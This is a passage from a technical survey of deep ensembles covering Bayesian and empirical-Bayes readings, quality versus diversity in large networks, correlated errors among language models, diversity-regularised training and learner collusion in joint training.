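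The two terms balance when the members are distributed like the posterior. Suppose the posterior for one parameter is a normal distribution with variance 1, and the members are bunched around its centre with variance ¼. A member at distance 1 from the centre is pulled inward with strength 1 and pushed outward with strength 4, so the members spread out. Once their variance reaches 1, the push at that distance is also 1 and the spreading stops.

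D'Angelo and Fortuin show that this rule follows the steepest descent of the KL divergence from the members' distribution to the posterior. The members are guaranteed to converge to the posterior as their number goes to infinity, provided that the similarity scores estimate the density correctly in that limit. This guarantee does not cover five networks with millions of parameters each, because five points give a very poor estimate of a density in so many dimensions.

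Repelling members in weight space can also produce networks that have different weights but make the same predictions. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore developed a version that repels members based on their outputs on a batch of training inputs. In their small regression problem, this version came close to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, while plain ensembles and weight-space repulsion were overconfident between the clusters of data. In Wilson and Izmailov's toy problem, however, the plain ensemble handled the gaps well, so small examples like these do not establish how closely plain ensembles approximate the posterior in general.

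Wild and colleagues proved convergence for a similar method that combines repulsion with random noise, and explained why such guarantees may matter little in practice. They trained 20 members on a one-parameter loss with 2,000 local minima, using plain, noisy and repulsive training from the same starting points. The members ended in the same minima under all three methods, and 16 of the 20 were alone in theirs. Repulsion has almost no effect on members that are already far apart, and the noise rarely moves them to another minimum. On eight regression data sets, none of the three methods was consistently best. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for El Niño forecasting, also concludes that ensembles with convergence guarantees do not beat naive ones.

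### The empirical Bayes reading

Another way to make plain ensembles Bayesian is to change the prior. Empirical Bayes uses the data to choose the prior, for instance by picking the one with the highest marginal likelihood. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that if any prior is allowed, the priors with the highest marginal likelihood put all their weight on parameter settings that fit the training data as well as possible. This is because the marginal likelihood is the average of the models' likelihoods, weighted by the prior, so it is highest when all the weight is on the models with the highest likelihood.

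If a prior puts weight only on maximum-likelihood models, every model with positive weight explains the data equally well, so updating on the data leaves the weights unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. Five maximum-likelihood networks with weights of one fifth form such a prior, so the ensemble's averaged prediction is an exact Bayesian model average. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no conflict between this result and the work of Wild and colleagues, who assume a prior fixed before seeing the data.

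The equality depends on every run reaching the exact maximum. If some runs fall slightly short, updating on the data makes the weights unequal. More importantly, a single maximum-likelihood network also meets the theorem's conditions, as do five copies of it, so the theorem can't explain why five different networks predict better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not rank the optimal priors, and suggest that the most diverse of them might work best. They also accept that such priors may be too strong, since Bayesian updating does not change them.

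This view also doesn't give a useful PAC-Bayes bound. The KL penalty would be zero because the prior and posterior are the same, but the bound requires a prior fixed before anyone sees the training data.

Whether ensemble members are samples from a Bayesian posterior remains unsettled. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) reports that deep ensembles are a promising way to approximate the posterior but are still hardly accepted as a Bayesian method. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) treats members as draws from separate peaks of the posterior and finds that ensembles improve log predictive density by 1.7–3.1% over their average member on data sizes seen in pre-training. Jensen's inequality guarantees some such improvement whether or not the members come from a posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*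 (2025) instead explains the members' spread through the bootstrap, which estimates how much a trained model would change if the data set were different.

### Averaging is not combination

The most basic objection to the Bayesian account predates deep ensembles. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002, often cited as 2000) responds to benchmark tests in which Bayesian model averaging did worse than other ways of combining models. Minka argued that this was unsurprising because Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the models generated all the data, and its weights express uncertainty about which one. Model combination instead looks for the best predictor in the larger class of all mixtures or votes that the models can form.

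Minka's example has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them and to class "x" otherwise. Each circle is also a classifier, which labels the points inside it "o" and those outside it "x". The correct class is always the one that at least two circles choose, so an equal vote is always right. Bayesian averaging instead moves its weight to the circle that fits the data slightly better than the others, and its accuracy falls as the training set grows. Minka adds that this happens whenever the models' error rates differ, even if they are 20% and 19.99%.

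Minka's remedy applies Bayes' rule to combinations of models rather than to individual models, so that the posterior converges to the best mixture or vote. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) studies a related method, Bayesian stacking, which eventually selects the best weighted average of the models. Its version of stacking, which updates the weights as each observation arrives, significantly outperformed Bayesian averaging in every case tested.

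Averaging and combination agree in the long run if the model class contains the truth. For example, we can add a model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 to the 0.2 and 0.8 models, so that the class contains the coin's true probability of 0.6. The table gives the expected log-loss of the Bayesian average, starting from equal weights.

| Flips seen | Only the 0.2 and 0.8 models | With the 0.6 model added |
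|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.682 |
| 10, with 6 heads | 0.740 | 0.677 |
| 100, with 60 heads | 0.778 | 0.673 |

The best possible log-loss is 0.673 in both cases. If the class contains the true model, the Bayesian average reaches this loss by selecting that model, and no combination can do better. Otherwise, only a mixture reaches it. Bayesian averaging also has a strong guarantee for small samples. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) quotes Domingos, who ran the benchmark tests, as saying that, given the correct model space and prior, no other method can consistently achieve lower error rates.

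### What each side predicts as data grow

Wilson and Izmailov accept Minka's distinction but count plain deep ensembles as averaging, because the members share one architecture and are not combined to represent something a single network can't. They therefore predict that a deep ensemble, like the Bayesian average, will collapse as the posterior concentrates. They think this collapse is often desirable, because a large network class contains many possible explanations, probably including a good one. Hauptvogel and Igel concede that the limit may matter little in practice for high-capacity networks, whose best single member may already be close to optimal.

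On the Bayesian view, if the architecture is fixed and the training data keeps growing, members should agree more on new examples from the same source, and the ensemble's advantage over a single network should shrink towards zero. If the gain instead comes from combining wrong models, it should level off above zero. In the coin example, the best mixture keeps an advantage of 0.105 over the best single model, however many flips there are. Networks that agree on every kind of photograph in the training data can still disagree on inputs from a different source, such as house numbers, and more photographs of the same kind won't necessarily resolve that.

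A gain that persists with more data would not by itself show that the model class is wrong. By Wild and colleagues' theorem, plain ensembles can keep members in worse minima that would have little weight in the posterior. Training may therefore continue to produce different networks even when the class contains the truth, and averaging them would cancel errors that come from the training procedure. A gain that vanishes would be evidence against a lasting benefit from combining networks, but it would be consistent both with a posterior that concentrates and with averaging that cancels errors caused by limited data. Telling these explanations apart requires changing the size of the network as well as the amount of data.

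## The view that member quality matters more than diversity in large networks

Abe and colleagues varied the size of the networks in an ensemble and found that the usual advice to make members differ more helps when the networks are small. Ensembles of large networks gain more from better members, even though better members agree more often.

### Trading quality for diversity

The argument starts from the identity that an ensemble's loss is its members' average loss minus the Jensen gap. Abe and colleagues draw this as a graph, with diversity (the gap) on the horizontal axis and the members' average loss on the vertical axis. Ensembles with equal loss lie on the same diagonal line, because 0.1 more diversity exactly offsets 0.1 more average loss. An ensemble improves by moving right, towards more diversity, or down, towards better members. Most ways of making members differ also make them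 worse, so the ensemble moves both right and up, and its loss falls only if it moves further right than up.

This trade works well for decision trees. When Abe and colleagues grew random forests of increasing depth on MNIST, the best forest was also the most diverse. They then ensembled ResNets of increasing width or depth on CIFAR-10. While the networks were small, increasing their size lowered the ensemble's loss and raised its diversity. Past a certain size, larger networks still improved the ensemble but reduced its diversity, so all further improvement came from better members.

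The turning point was easier to locate in a random feature classifier, which passes the input through a fixed random transformation and trains only the final layer. Diversity peaked at about the interpolation threshold, the size at which the classifier could first fit its training data perfectly. Abe and colleagues expect the same of ResNets but could not confirm it, because their training included penalties that blur the threshold.

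Theoretical work suggests that diversity may matter less in very large models because the variance between training runs falls as models grow. In Wood and colleagues' analysis, the diversity of members with the same architecture and training can't exceed that variance.

### Why confident members lose by disagreeing

Abe and colleagues also give a geometric explanation. With three classes, every possible prediction is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents complete certainty in one class. Large networks put most of their predictions close to the correct corner. When the members' predictions are already there, one member can only differ from the others by moving away from that corner, which also moves the ensemble's average away from it.

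Suppose four members all give the right label a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's log-loss is 0.010 and its diversity is zero. If one member drops to 0.70, the diversity rises to 0.011, but the average prediction falls to 0.9175 and the log-loss rises to 0.086. The members' average loss rises about eight times as much as the diversity. Members that start at 0.50 can move far in either direction. Two of them can move to 0.90 and 0.10 without changing the average prediction, and the ensemble improves if the first rises by more than the second falls.

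A training method could avoid this harm by creating disagreement only where the ensemble was wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which predictions were errors. When Abe and colleagues rewarded members for differing, most of the test images affected by the added disagreement were ones that a plain deep ensemble already classified correctly. This was also true of small networks, but they make more uncertain or wrong predictions, which disagreement can improve. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks, by contrast, made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95% of those were right.

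The geometric argument covers only correct predictions. Suppose a two-class network always gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99 but is right only 95% of the time. Its expected log-loss is 0.240. Lowering its confidence to 0.95 raises the loss slightly on correct predictions but lowers it more on wrong ones, so the expected loss falls to 0.199. Overconfident networks could therefore gain from disagreement even though most of their confident answers are right, and the geometric argument alone can't show whether this gain outweighs the harm to correct predictions. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks to disagree, accuracy and log-loss both tended to get worse.

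Regression avoids this problem because its predictions have no upper limit. If the correct value is 1, members that predict 0.9 and 1.1 average to 1, but a classifier cannot offset a probability of 0.9 with one of 1.1. To test this, Abe and colleagues trained large image classifiers with the squared loss, as if the class labels were numbers to predict. Encouraging diversity improved 12 of 16 such ensembles.

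Label smoothing should help for a related reason. It trains a classifier to predict a probability somewhat below 1 for the true label, such as 0.91 in a ten-class problem. This keeps predictions away from the corner, so members can move in both directions. In Abe and colleagues' test, label smoothing reduced the harm from encouraging diversity but did not remove it.

### Choosing members from a pool

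Two architectures can be equally accurate and still fail on different images, so combining them adds diversity without lowering the quality of the members. Abe and colleagues tested how much this diversity helps, using 304 separately trained networks that covered 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. They formed 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet by repeatedly drawing four networks of similar quality at random. For comparison, they built 22 ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet, each from networks of a single architecture.

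When members were equally good on average, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks and were among the least diverse. Weak architectures such as AlexNet differed a great deal from one another, while strong ones such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 made very similar predictions despite their different designs. The same pattern held on two collections of shifted or corrupted images. Abe and colleagues call this an opportunity cost, because choosing members for diversity means passing over better ones.

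Part of the pattern comes from how they measure diversity. A log-loss is never negative, so the Jensen gap can't exceed the members' average loss. Diversity can be at most 0.2 for members with an average loss of 0.2, compared with 1.5 for members with an average loss of 1.5. Strong members would therefore look less diverse than weak ones even if they disagreed on the same share of their mistakes. The pool also ranged from old, weak designs to much stronger ones, so moving to better members offered a large gain. That gain isn't available when choosing among networks of equal quality, and in that case the mixed ensembles did better.

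### Disagreement per error

A fairer comparison measures disagreement relative to the number of errors. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, do this for majority votes. Let e again be the members' average error rate and d the probability that two members drawn by their voting weights disagree. They define

improvement rate = (e − error of the vote) / e, and disagreement–error ratio = d / e.

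The improvement rate is the share of the average member's errors that voting removes. In the earlier example of three independent voters, each with a 30% error rate, it is (0.30 − 0.216)/0.30 = 0.28. Their average disagreement is also 0.28, so the disagreement–error ratio is 0.28/0.30 = 0.93.

The theory needs one condition, called competence, to exclude votes that make things worse. Let w again be the share of the voting weight on members that get an example wrong. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and ½,

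P(t ≤ w < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ w ≤ 1 − t).

Roughly, examples on which a minority of members is wrong must be at least as common as examples on which a similarly narrow majority is wrong. The earlier case of three members and six examples, where the vote did worse than its members, does not meet this condition because no example had exactly one wrong member.

Competence is enough to guarantee that a vote never does worse than its average member. Let w be the fraction of members that are wrong on an example. When w = 2/3, the vote's error is 1 and the members' average error is 2/3, so voting increases the error by 1/3. When w = 1/3, the vote is right, so voting reduces the error by 1/3. Competence ensures that the total reduction is at least as large as the total increase.

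For K classes, Theisen and colleagues then prove that a competent ensemble satisfies

d/e ≥ improvement rate ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × d/e − (3K − 4)/K.

The upper limit holds because a vote can correct a member's mistake only where the two differ, and members differ from the vote no more often, on average, than they differ from each other. The lower limit holds because competence halves the tandem-loss bound on the vote's error. With two classes, the bound falls from 4e − 2d to 2e − d, so the improvement rate is at least d/e − 1. With more classes, two members can disagree while both are wrong, which doesn't help the vote, so the formula discounts some of the disagreement.

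The lower limit is positive when the ratio exceeds (3K − 4)/(2K − 2), which is 1 for two classes and about 1.44 for ten. The table applies the two-class result to independent voters that are each wrong 30% of the time.

| Voters | Disagreement–error ratio | Guaranteed improvement rate | Actual improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 11 | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

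Ortega and colleagues' inequality could not guarantee any improvement for these voters, however many there were, so the competence condition strengthens the guarantee considerably. The upper limit is less useful, because a ratio of 0.8 still allows a vote to remove up to 80% of the errors. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the gain is small when the ratio is just below 1.

Theisen and colleagues therefore measured both quantities. Competence held in nearly all their tests, with small violations on two of seven text-classification tasks using BERT, an early language model. Both of those tasks had little test data. In six of eight settings, the improvement rate rose almost linearly with the ratio (a correlation of at least 0.96), and in the other two the correlation was about 0.8. Some of this correlation may be automatic, because the improvement rate and the ratio both have the average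 error rate as their denominator. The line's slope also differed between types of model on the same data, so the ratio is not the only influence on the improvement rate.

The most important factor was whether the members interpolated their training data. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of width and batch size. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 was interpolating, and the ratio often dropped sharply just past the interpolation threshold. Ensembles of 25 BERT models, which are very large for the small data sets used, had ratios below 1 on all seven tasks, and combining the models helped little. Networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo do not interpolate. Their ensembles had ratios above 1, and combining the networks helped a lot.

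Random forests behave differently because a tree stops growing once it makes no errors on its training examples. As the trees grew, the ratio and the improvement rate rose until that threshold and then stayed level, which helps explain why voting works so well for trees of any size.

### Language models that fail together

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, even though companies train them separately, with different designs and partly different data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, with 71 and 349 models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% by chance) and 42% on the second (13% by chance). Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more. More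 accurate pairs also agreed more, even after the analysis allowed for these shared features.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their measure is therefore

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

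where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. On two-choice questions, independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of questions. A pair that agrees on 91% scores 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of this trend. Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys could explain some of it, because good models would all give the same correct answer to a mislabelled question and be marked wrong.

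A vote gains less when models share wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Choosing models from different companies doesn't necessarily help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that pairs from different companies had less correlated errors than pairs from one family, but accepted the same false claims about as often.

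Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on the lost independence. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) r),

where k is the number of models and r is their average error correlation. This is the earlier formula for averaging correlated errors in another form, and it gives 2.2 votes for the nine models. No number of models with the same correlation could provide more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates and independent errors. On two other data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective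 number of votes to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

These comparisons are stricter than Jensen's inequality or the competence theorem because they measure the vote against its best member, which can't be identified without the correct answers. A vote with equal weights also lets weaker models outvote a stronger one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) separates this effect from that of shared errors. Across all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best member, by 2 percentage points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, combining three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the single best model. Diversity therefore helped among models of similar accuracy, as it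 did for image networks.

Correlations between pairs of models can't fully predict how accurate a group's majority vote will be. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. In one case, exactly two models are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, so the vote is wrong 75% of the time. In another, exactly one model is wrong on three quarters of the questions and all three on the rest, so the vote is wrong 25% of the time. The tandem loss is the same in both cases, so a bound that uses only pairwise errors gives the same value for both.

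Chen proposes measuring the share of questions on which every model fails, because no rule that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on those. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of the questions, so no vote or selection rule could be right more than 94.8% of the time. The best single model was right on 83.6%. Removing the multiple-choice options from 79 graduate-level science questions raised the number that every model failed from 0 to 10.

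Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out when quality alone should decide which models to combine. If the models' errors on true-or-false questions are independent, the best group of any given size consists of the most accurate models. Correlated errors break this rule and also set a floor on the error. In their model, each answer depends on a normally distributed score, and r is the correlation between any two models' scores. If each model errs with probability ε, the error of an unlimited group with the best possible combination rule approaches

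Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε) / √r ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 80% accuracy and r = 0.5, the floor is about 12%.

They also tested a method that adds one model at a time, choosing the one whose answers provide the most new information. On medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, it outperformed choosing the most accurate models at the same cost. This result need not contradict the selection experiment of Abe and colleagues. They combined only networks of similar quality, so their experiment could not show whether replacing a strong member with a slightly weaker one that makes different mistakes would have improved the ensemble.

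## Does training members to differ improve the ensemble?

Turkmen and colleagues selected from models that were already trained. The second-order bounds suggest making the members differ during training, by subtracting a diversity term from the training loss. The baseline for comparison is the plain deep ensemble.

### Networks that start out identical

Masegosa tested the idea in the same paper that derived the bound, using small networks with 20 hidden units on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks classified the images in one task and completed half-hidden images in the other, as in the tests by Morningstar and colleagues. For the completion task, they treated each pixel either as a continuous value with normal noise or as black or white.

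All members of an ensemble started from the same random weights and saw the same batches of data. Without the diversity term they would have stayed identical, so Masegosa could attribute any gain to that term. The table gives the reduction in test log-loss relative to a single network, calculated from the log-likelihoods in Masegosa's appendix.

| Task | Simple term, 2 members | Simple term, 3 members | Tighter term, 2 members | Tighter term, 3 members |
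|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, classification | 2.2% | 3.8% | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| Clothing, completion (continuous) | 0.0% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 19.9% |
| Clothing, completion (black or white) | 0.1% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10, classification | 2.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, completion (continuous) | 0.0% | 10.4% | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, completion (black or white) | 0.0% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 17.4% |

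With the diversity term, an ensemble of otherwise identical networks outperforms a single network. But Masegosa did not train a plain deep ensemble, so the experiment can't show whether the term improves on one. Three networks with different random initializations would also have beaten a single network, possibly by more.

It is also unclear how the identical members came apart. Let p be the probability that a member gives to the true label, μ the members' average, and m the highest probability that any model can give it. Differentiating the simple second-order objective shows that each member moves in the same direction as in ordinary log-loss training, but with its step on that example multiplied by

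1 + p(p − μ)/m².

Training on the log-loss of the averaged prediction multiplies the step by p/μ instead, the same factor Liu and colleagues used. The table gives both multipliers for two members and m = 1.

| Probabilities for the true label | Plain ensemble | Simple second-order term | Loss of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 1 and 1 | 1.18 and 0.90 | 1.29 and 0.71 |
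| 0.99 and 0.97 | 1 and 1 | 1.01 and 0.99 | 1.01 and 0.99 |

In the first row, members that agree get identical steps under every method. Two networks with the same weights and the same data would therefore stay identical if the computer did exact arithmetic. Masegosa's appendix gives the optimiser, batch size and number of epochs, but not what makes identical members start to differ. Rounding errors are the most likely cause, since a tiny difference between two members can grow if the diversity term rewards it strongly enough.

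The results only partly fit this guess. With the simple term, two-member ensembles scored almost exactly the same as a single network on all four completion tasks, as expected if the members never separated. On the continuous clothing task, the two log-likelihoods match to seven digits. The tighter term pushes members apart more strongly, and its two-member ensembles improved in every case. But three-member ensembles with the simple term also improved, by about 10%, and rounding errors alone don't explain why three members would separate when two did not.

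Masegosa also tested the method on artificial data, where it is possible to know whether the model class is right. The networks learned a noisy sinusoid while assuming a fixed amount of noise. When the real noise was much larger than assumed, a single network had a test log-loss of 50.4, compared with 39.0 for an ensemble trained with the simple term and 15.9 for one trained with the tighter term. When the assumed noise was correct, the single network had a loss of 1.41 and the two ensembles had losses of 2.51 and 2.56. Masegosa describes the ensembles' predictions here as closely matching those of the standard methods, but their losses were clearly higher. The guarantee against doing worse than the best single model does not apply, because the ensemble learned from a sample.

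### Four members against four members

Ortega and colleagues made the missing comparison by training ensembles of four networks either separately or jointly on the second-order bound, with different random starts in both cases. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The smallest network, MLP50, had one layer of 50 hidden units and predicted wine quality under the squared loss. LeNet5 and ResNet20 classified photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100.

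Training on the bound gave more diverse and more accurate ensembles of MLP50 and LeNet5 networks. For ResNet20, it hardly raised diversity, and the ensembles did about as well as plain ones or worse. Similarly, Futami and colleagues found that plain ensembles of ResNet-32 networks beat ensembles trained on either of two second-order bounds.

For the squared loss, the Krogh–Vedelsby identity implies that the bound's training objective equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, so the four networks train as one model. Ortega and colleagues note that negative correlation learning, a method from 1999, does the same at full strength. The success with MLP50 therefore shows that joint training worked on a very small network.

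They also measured how close their inequalities came to the true ensemble loss on test data. The squared-error version was exact, as the theory requires. The log-loss version, which used Masegosa's tighter term, was fairly close, and the majority-vote version was loose.

The inequality's looseness matters for predicting whether an ensemble will beat its best member. Every plain ensemble of image classifiers met the theorem's condition under the log-loss and beat its best member. None met the condition for majority voting, but they all beat their best member there too. For wine quality, plain ensembles often failed to beat their best member, which Ortega and colleagues attribute to the very low diversity of separately trained MLP50 networks.

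Further experiments with two to five members support that diagnosis. Adding members barely increased the diversity of plain MLP50 or LeNet5 ensembles, but it kept increasing the diversity of ResNet20 ensembles. Ortega and colleagues suspect that random starts lead simple networks to different solutions less effectively, so a diversity term could help them more.

LeNet5 ensembles got worse as they grew, and Ortega and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. When members are trained separately, Mattei and Garreau's theorem shows that an ensemble's log-loss cannot increase on average as it grows, so the cause would have to be chance over five seeds or some detail of the training. The theorem does not cover jointly trained ensembles of different sizes, because adding a member changes how all the others train.

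### Why the training signal fades

Ortega and colleagues attribute the failure on ResNet20 to the interpolation regime. The diversity term on the training data, like the Jensen gap, can't exceed the members' average training loss. If that average is 0.002, the term can contribute at most 0.002 to the objective. They measured both quantities and found them much smaller for ResNet20 than for LeNet5.

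The multipliers in the last table show the same effect on a single example. When two members give a training label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, training on the bound changes their steps by about 1% compared with plain training. The steps are already small because both members fit the example. Even training on the loss of the averaged prediction hardly differs from plain training here.

Diversity on new data doesn't shrink in the same way. Two networks that agree on every training image may assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label of a new image. The simple diversity term for that image is 0.08, about 1,600 times its value when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97. Ortega and colleagues prove that the expected diversity is positive whenever two members make different predictions on some input that can occur, but the proof doesn't give its size.

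The training objective therefore can't capture most of the diversity that matters under the bound. The diversity term can still make members differ early in training, when even a large network predicts poorly. On ResNet20 this evidently helped little. It is still unclear whether a stronger effect, sustained for longer, would do better.

### Pushing harder

Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles on four image data sets, usually with four members each. They changed the training loss using one of four terms: the variance term of Ortega and colleagues, two measures of how far apart the members' predicted distributions were, and the Jensen gap. They tried many values of a setting, γ, that controlled each term's effect. Zero gave a plain ensemble, negative values encouraged the members to differ, and positive values encouraged them to agree.

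For the Jensen gap, the setting has a simple meaning. The training loss is

loss of the averaged prediction + (1 + γ) × Jensen gap.

At γ = 0, this loss is the members' average loss, as in a plain ensemble. At γ = −1, only the loss of the averaged prediction remains, so the members train as one model. Values in between add a penalty for part of the members' disagreement to the loss of the averaged prediction.

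Abe and colleagues classed ResNet 8 and LeNet as small networks, and ResNet 18, VGG 11, WideResNet 28-10 and DenseNet as large ones. They compared each ensemble's test accuracy with that of plain ensembles and treated a difference as real if it exceeded two standard errors.

| Change to training | Network size | Ensembles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members pushed to differ | Small | 86 | 73% improved |
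| Members pushed to differ | Large | 134 | 61% got worse, 29% did not change significantly |
| Members pushed to agree | Small | 82 | 56% got worse, 40% did not change significantly, 4% improved |
| Members pushed to agree | Large | 149 | 74% did as well or better |

In these experiments, a strong push made the large networks in an ensemble disagree more on test images. But each network also became much worse, which outweighed the benefit of the disagreement, and some ensembles were less accurate than a single ordinary network. Ortega and colleagues had found that a weak push hardly changes large networks.

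The percentages count every strength that Abe and colleagues tried, including ones that a sensible user would reject after looking at validation data. Such a user wants to know whether any strength helps. About a tenth of the large ensembles improved, which is more than chance alone would produce but far below the share among small networks.

The pattern held for accuracy on standard test images, and also for log-loss, calibration and CIFAR10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. For simple networks on tabular data, where the inputs are rows of numbers, the results for medium-sized networks fell between those for small and large ones.

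Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet 18 networks on ImageNet, which has about a thousand kinds of object, using the Jensen gap to control how much the members differed. The plain ensemble classified 71.49% of test images correctly. When the members were pushed to differ, accuracy fell to 71.10% at γ = −0.5 and to 70.16% at γ = −0.9, the strongest setting. Pushing them slightly towards agreement, at γ = 0.1, gave 71.37%. The runs took too much computation to repeat, so it is unclear how much of these differences is noise, though accuracy did fall steadily as the push to differ grew.

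The geometry of confident predictions explains why pushing members to differ does harm. Abe and colleagues say less about why agreement does no harm. They suggest that penalising disagreement may, like greater size, reduce the variance between training runs, but they do not test this.

### Learner collusion

At γ = −1, the training loss is exactly the loss of the averaged prediction, which is what users care about. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) reports that, although it optimizes this loss directly, joint training did worse than separate training on ImageNet. This was true for all eight network designs tested, with three to ten members per ensemble.

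| Network | Members | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 3 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| DenseNet | 3 | 70.62% | 60.81% |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | 5 | 56.25% | 42.69% |

Some earlier work had reported excellent results from joint training. According to Jeffares and colleagues, a later paper showed that in the successful versions, the researchers had unknowingly trained the members separately. For example, averaging the members' losses gives the same objective as a plain ensemble, even if all the networks are in one program.

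"Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion" traces the failure to some members shifting their predictions in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the average. For example, suppose two members both predict 21 degrees for a day that turned out to be 20. If one adds 3 degrees and the other subtracts 3, they now disagree by 6 degrees, but their average is still 21 and the ensemble is no more accurate.

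| Case | Forecasts | Average forecast | Members' average squared error | Diversity | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training day, no shift | 21 and 21 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Training day, opposite shifts | 24 and 18 | 21 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| New day, shifts no longer cancel | 24 and 20 | 22 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

In the second row, diversity has risen from 0 to 9, but both members forecast worse and the ensemble is no better. Joint training does not prevent this, since its loss is 1 either way. Separate training would penalize the shifts because they raise the members' average error from 1 to 10. Even adding a tenth of the diversity to the joint training loss would raise it from 1 to 1.9.

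Each network learns its own shift from the training data, so two shifts that cancel there may not cancel on a new input. In the third row, one member shifts by 3 degrees and the other by only 1, so the ensemble's squared error is 4 instead of 1. Jeffares and colleagues found that collusion can lower the training loss but that the improvement doesn't carry over to new data, so the gap between training and test performance is larger than with separate training.

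The same thing can happen with probabilities. If two members both give the true label probability 0.7, their averaged prediction is the same as that of two members that give it 0.9 and 0.5, so the joint training loss is 0.357 for both pairs. The simple second-order bound is 0.357 for the first pair and 0.379 for the second, so minimizing it still favors the pair that agrees. In general, the bound never falls below the ensemble's loss and equals it when all members agree, so for any fixed averaged prediction the bound is lowest when every member makes that prediction.

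A second-order bound therefore favours members that differ only if no single model can make the averaged prediction, as with the biased coin. A large image classifier can usually output whatever probabilities the average would give on the training images, so the bound doesn't favour members that disagree there. This makes the bound safer than joint training, and also helps explain why training large classifiers on it brings so little improvement.

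Morningstar and colleagues' successes with joint training on regression are consistent with this, since no single network there could express the true distribution, which left room for a joint loss to help. Collusion is still a danger for small networks and for regression. Abe and colleagues note that Jeffares and colleagues found such degenerate solutions in both. But collusion need not spoil the result, since MLP50 improved on wine quality and Abe and colleagues saw gains with large networks trained on the squared loss.

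### Members that hardly differ

Ensembles still need diversity, and BatchEnsemble, a method designed to reduce the memory and computation they use, shows what happens when members have too little. In each layer, all members share one large weight matrix, and each member has two short vectors of its own that rescale the matrix's rows and columns. For a layer with a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, four separate networks need 4 million weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 1,008,000. BatchEnsemble can also run all its members in a single pass.

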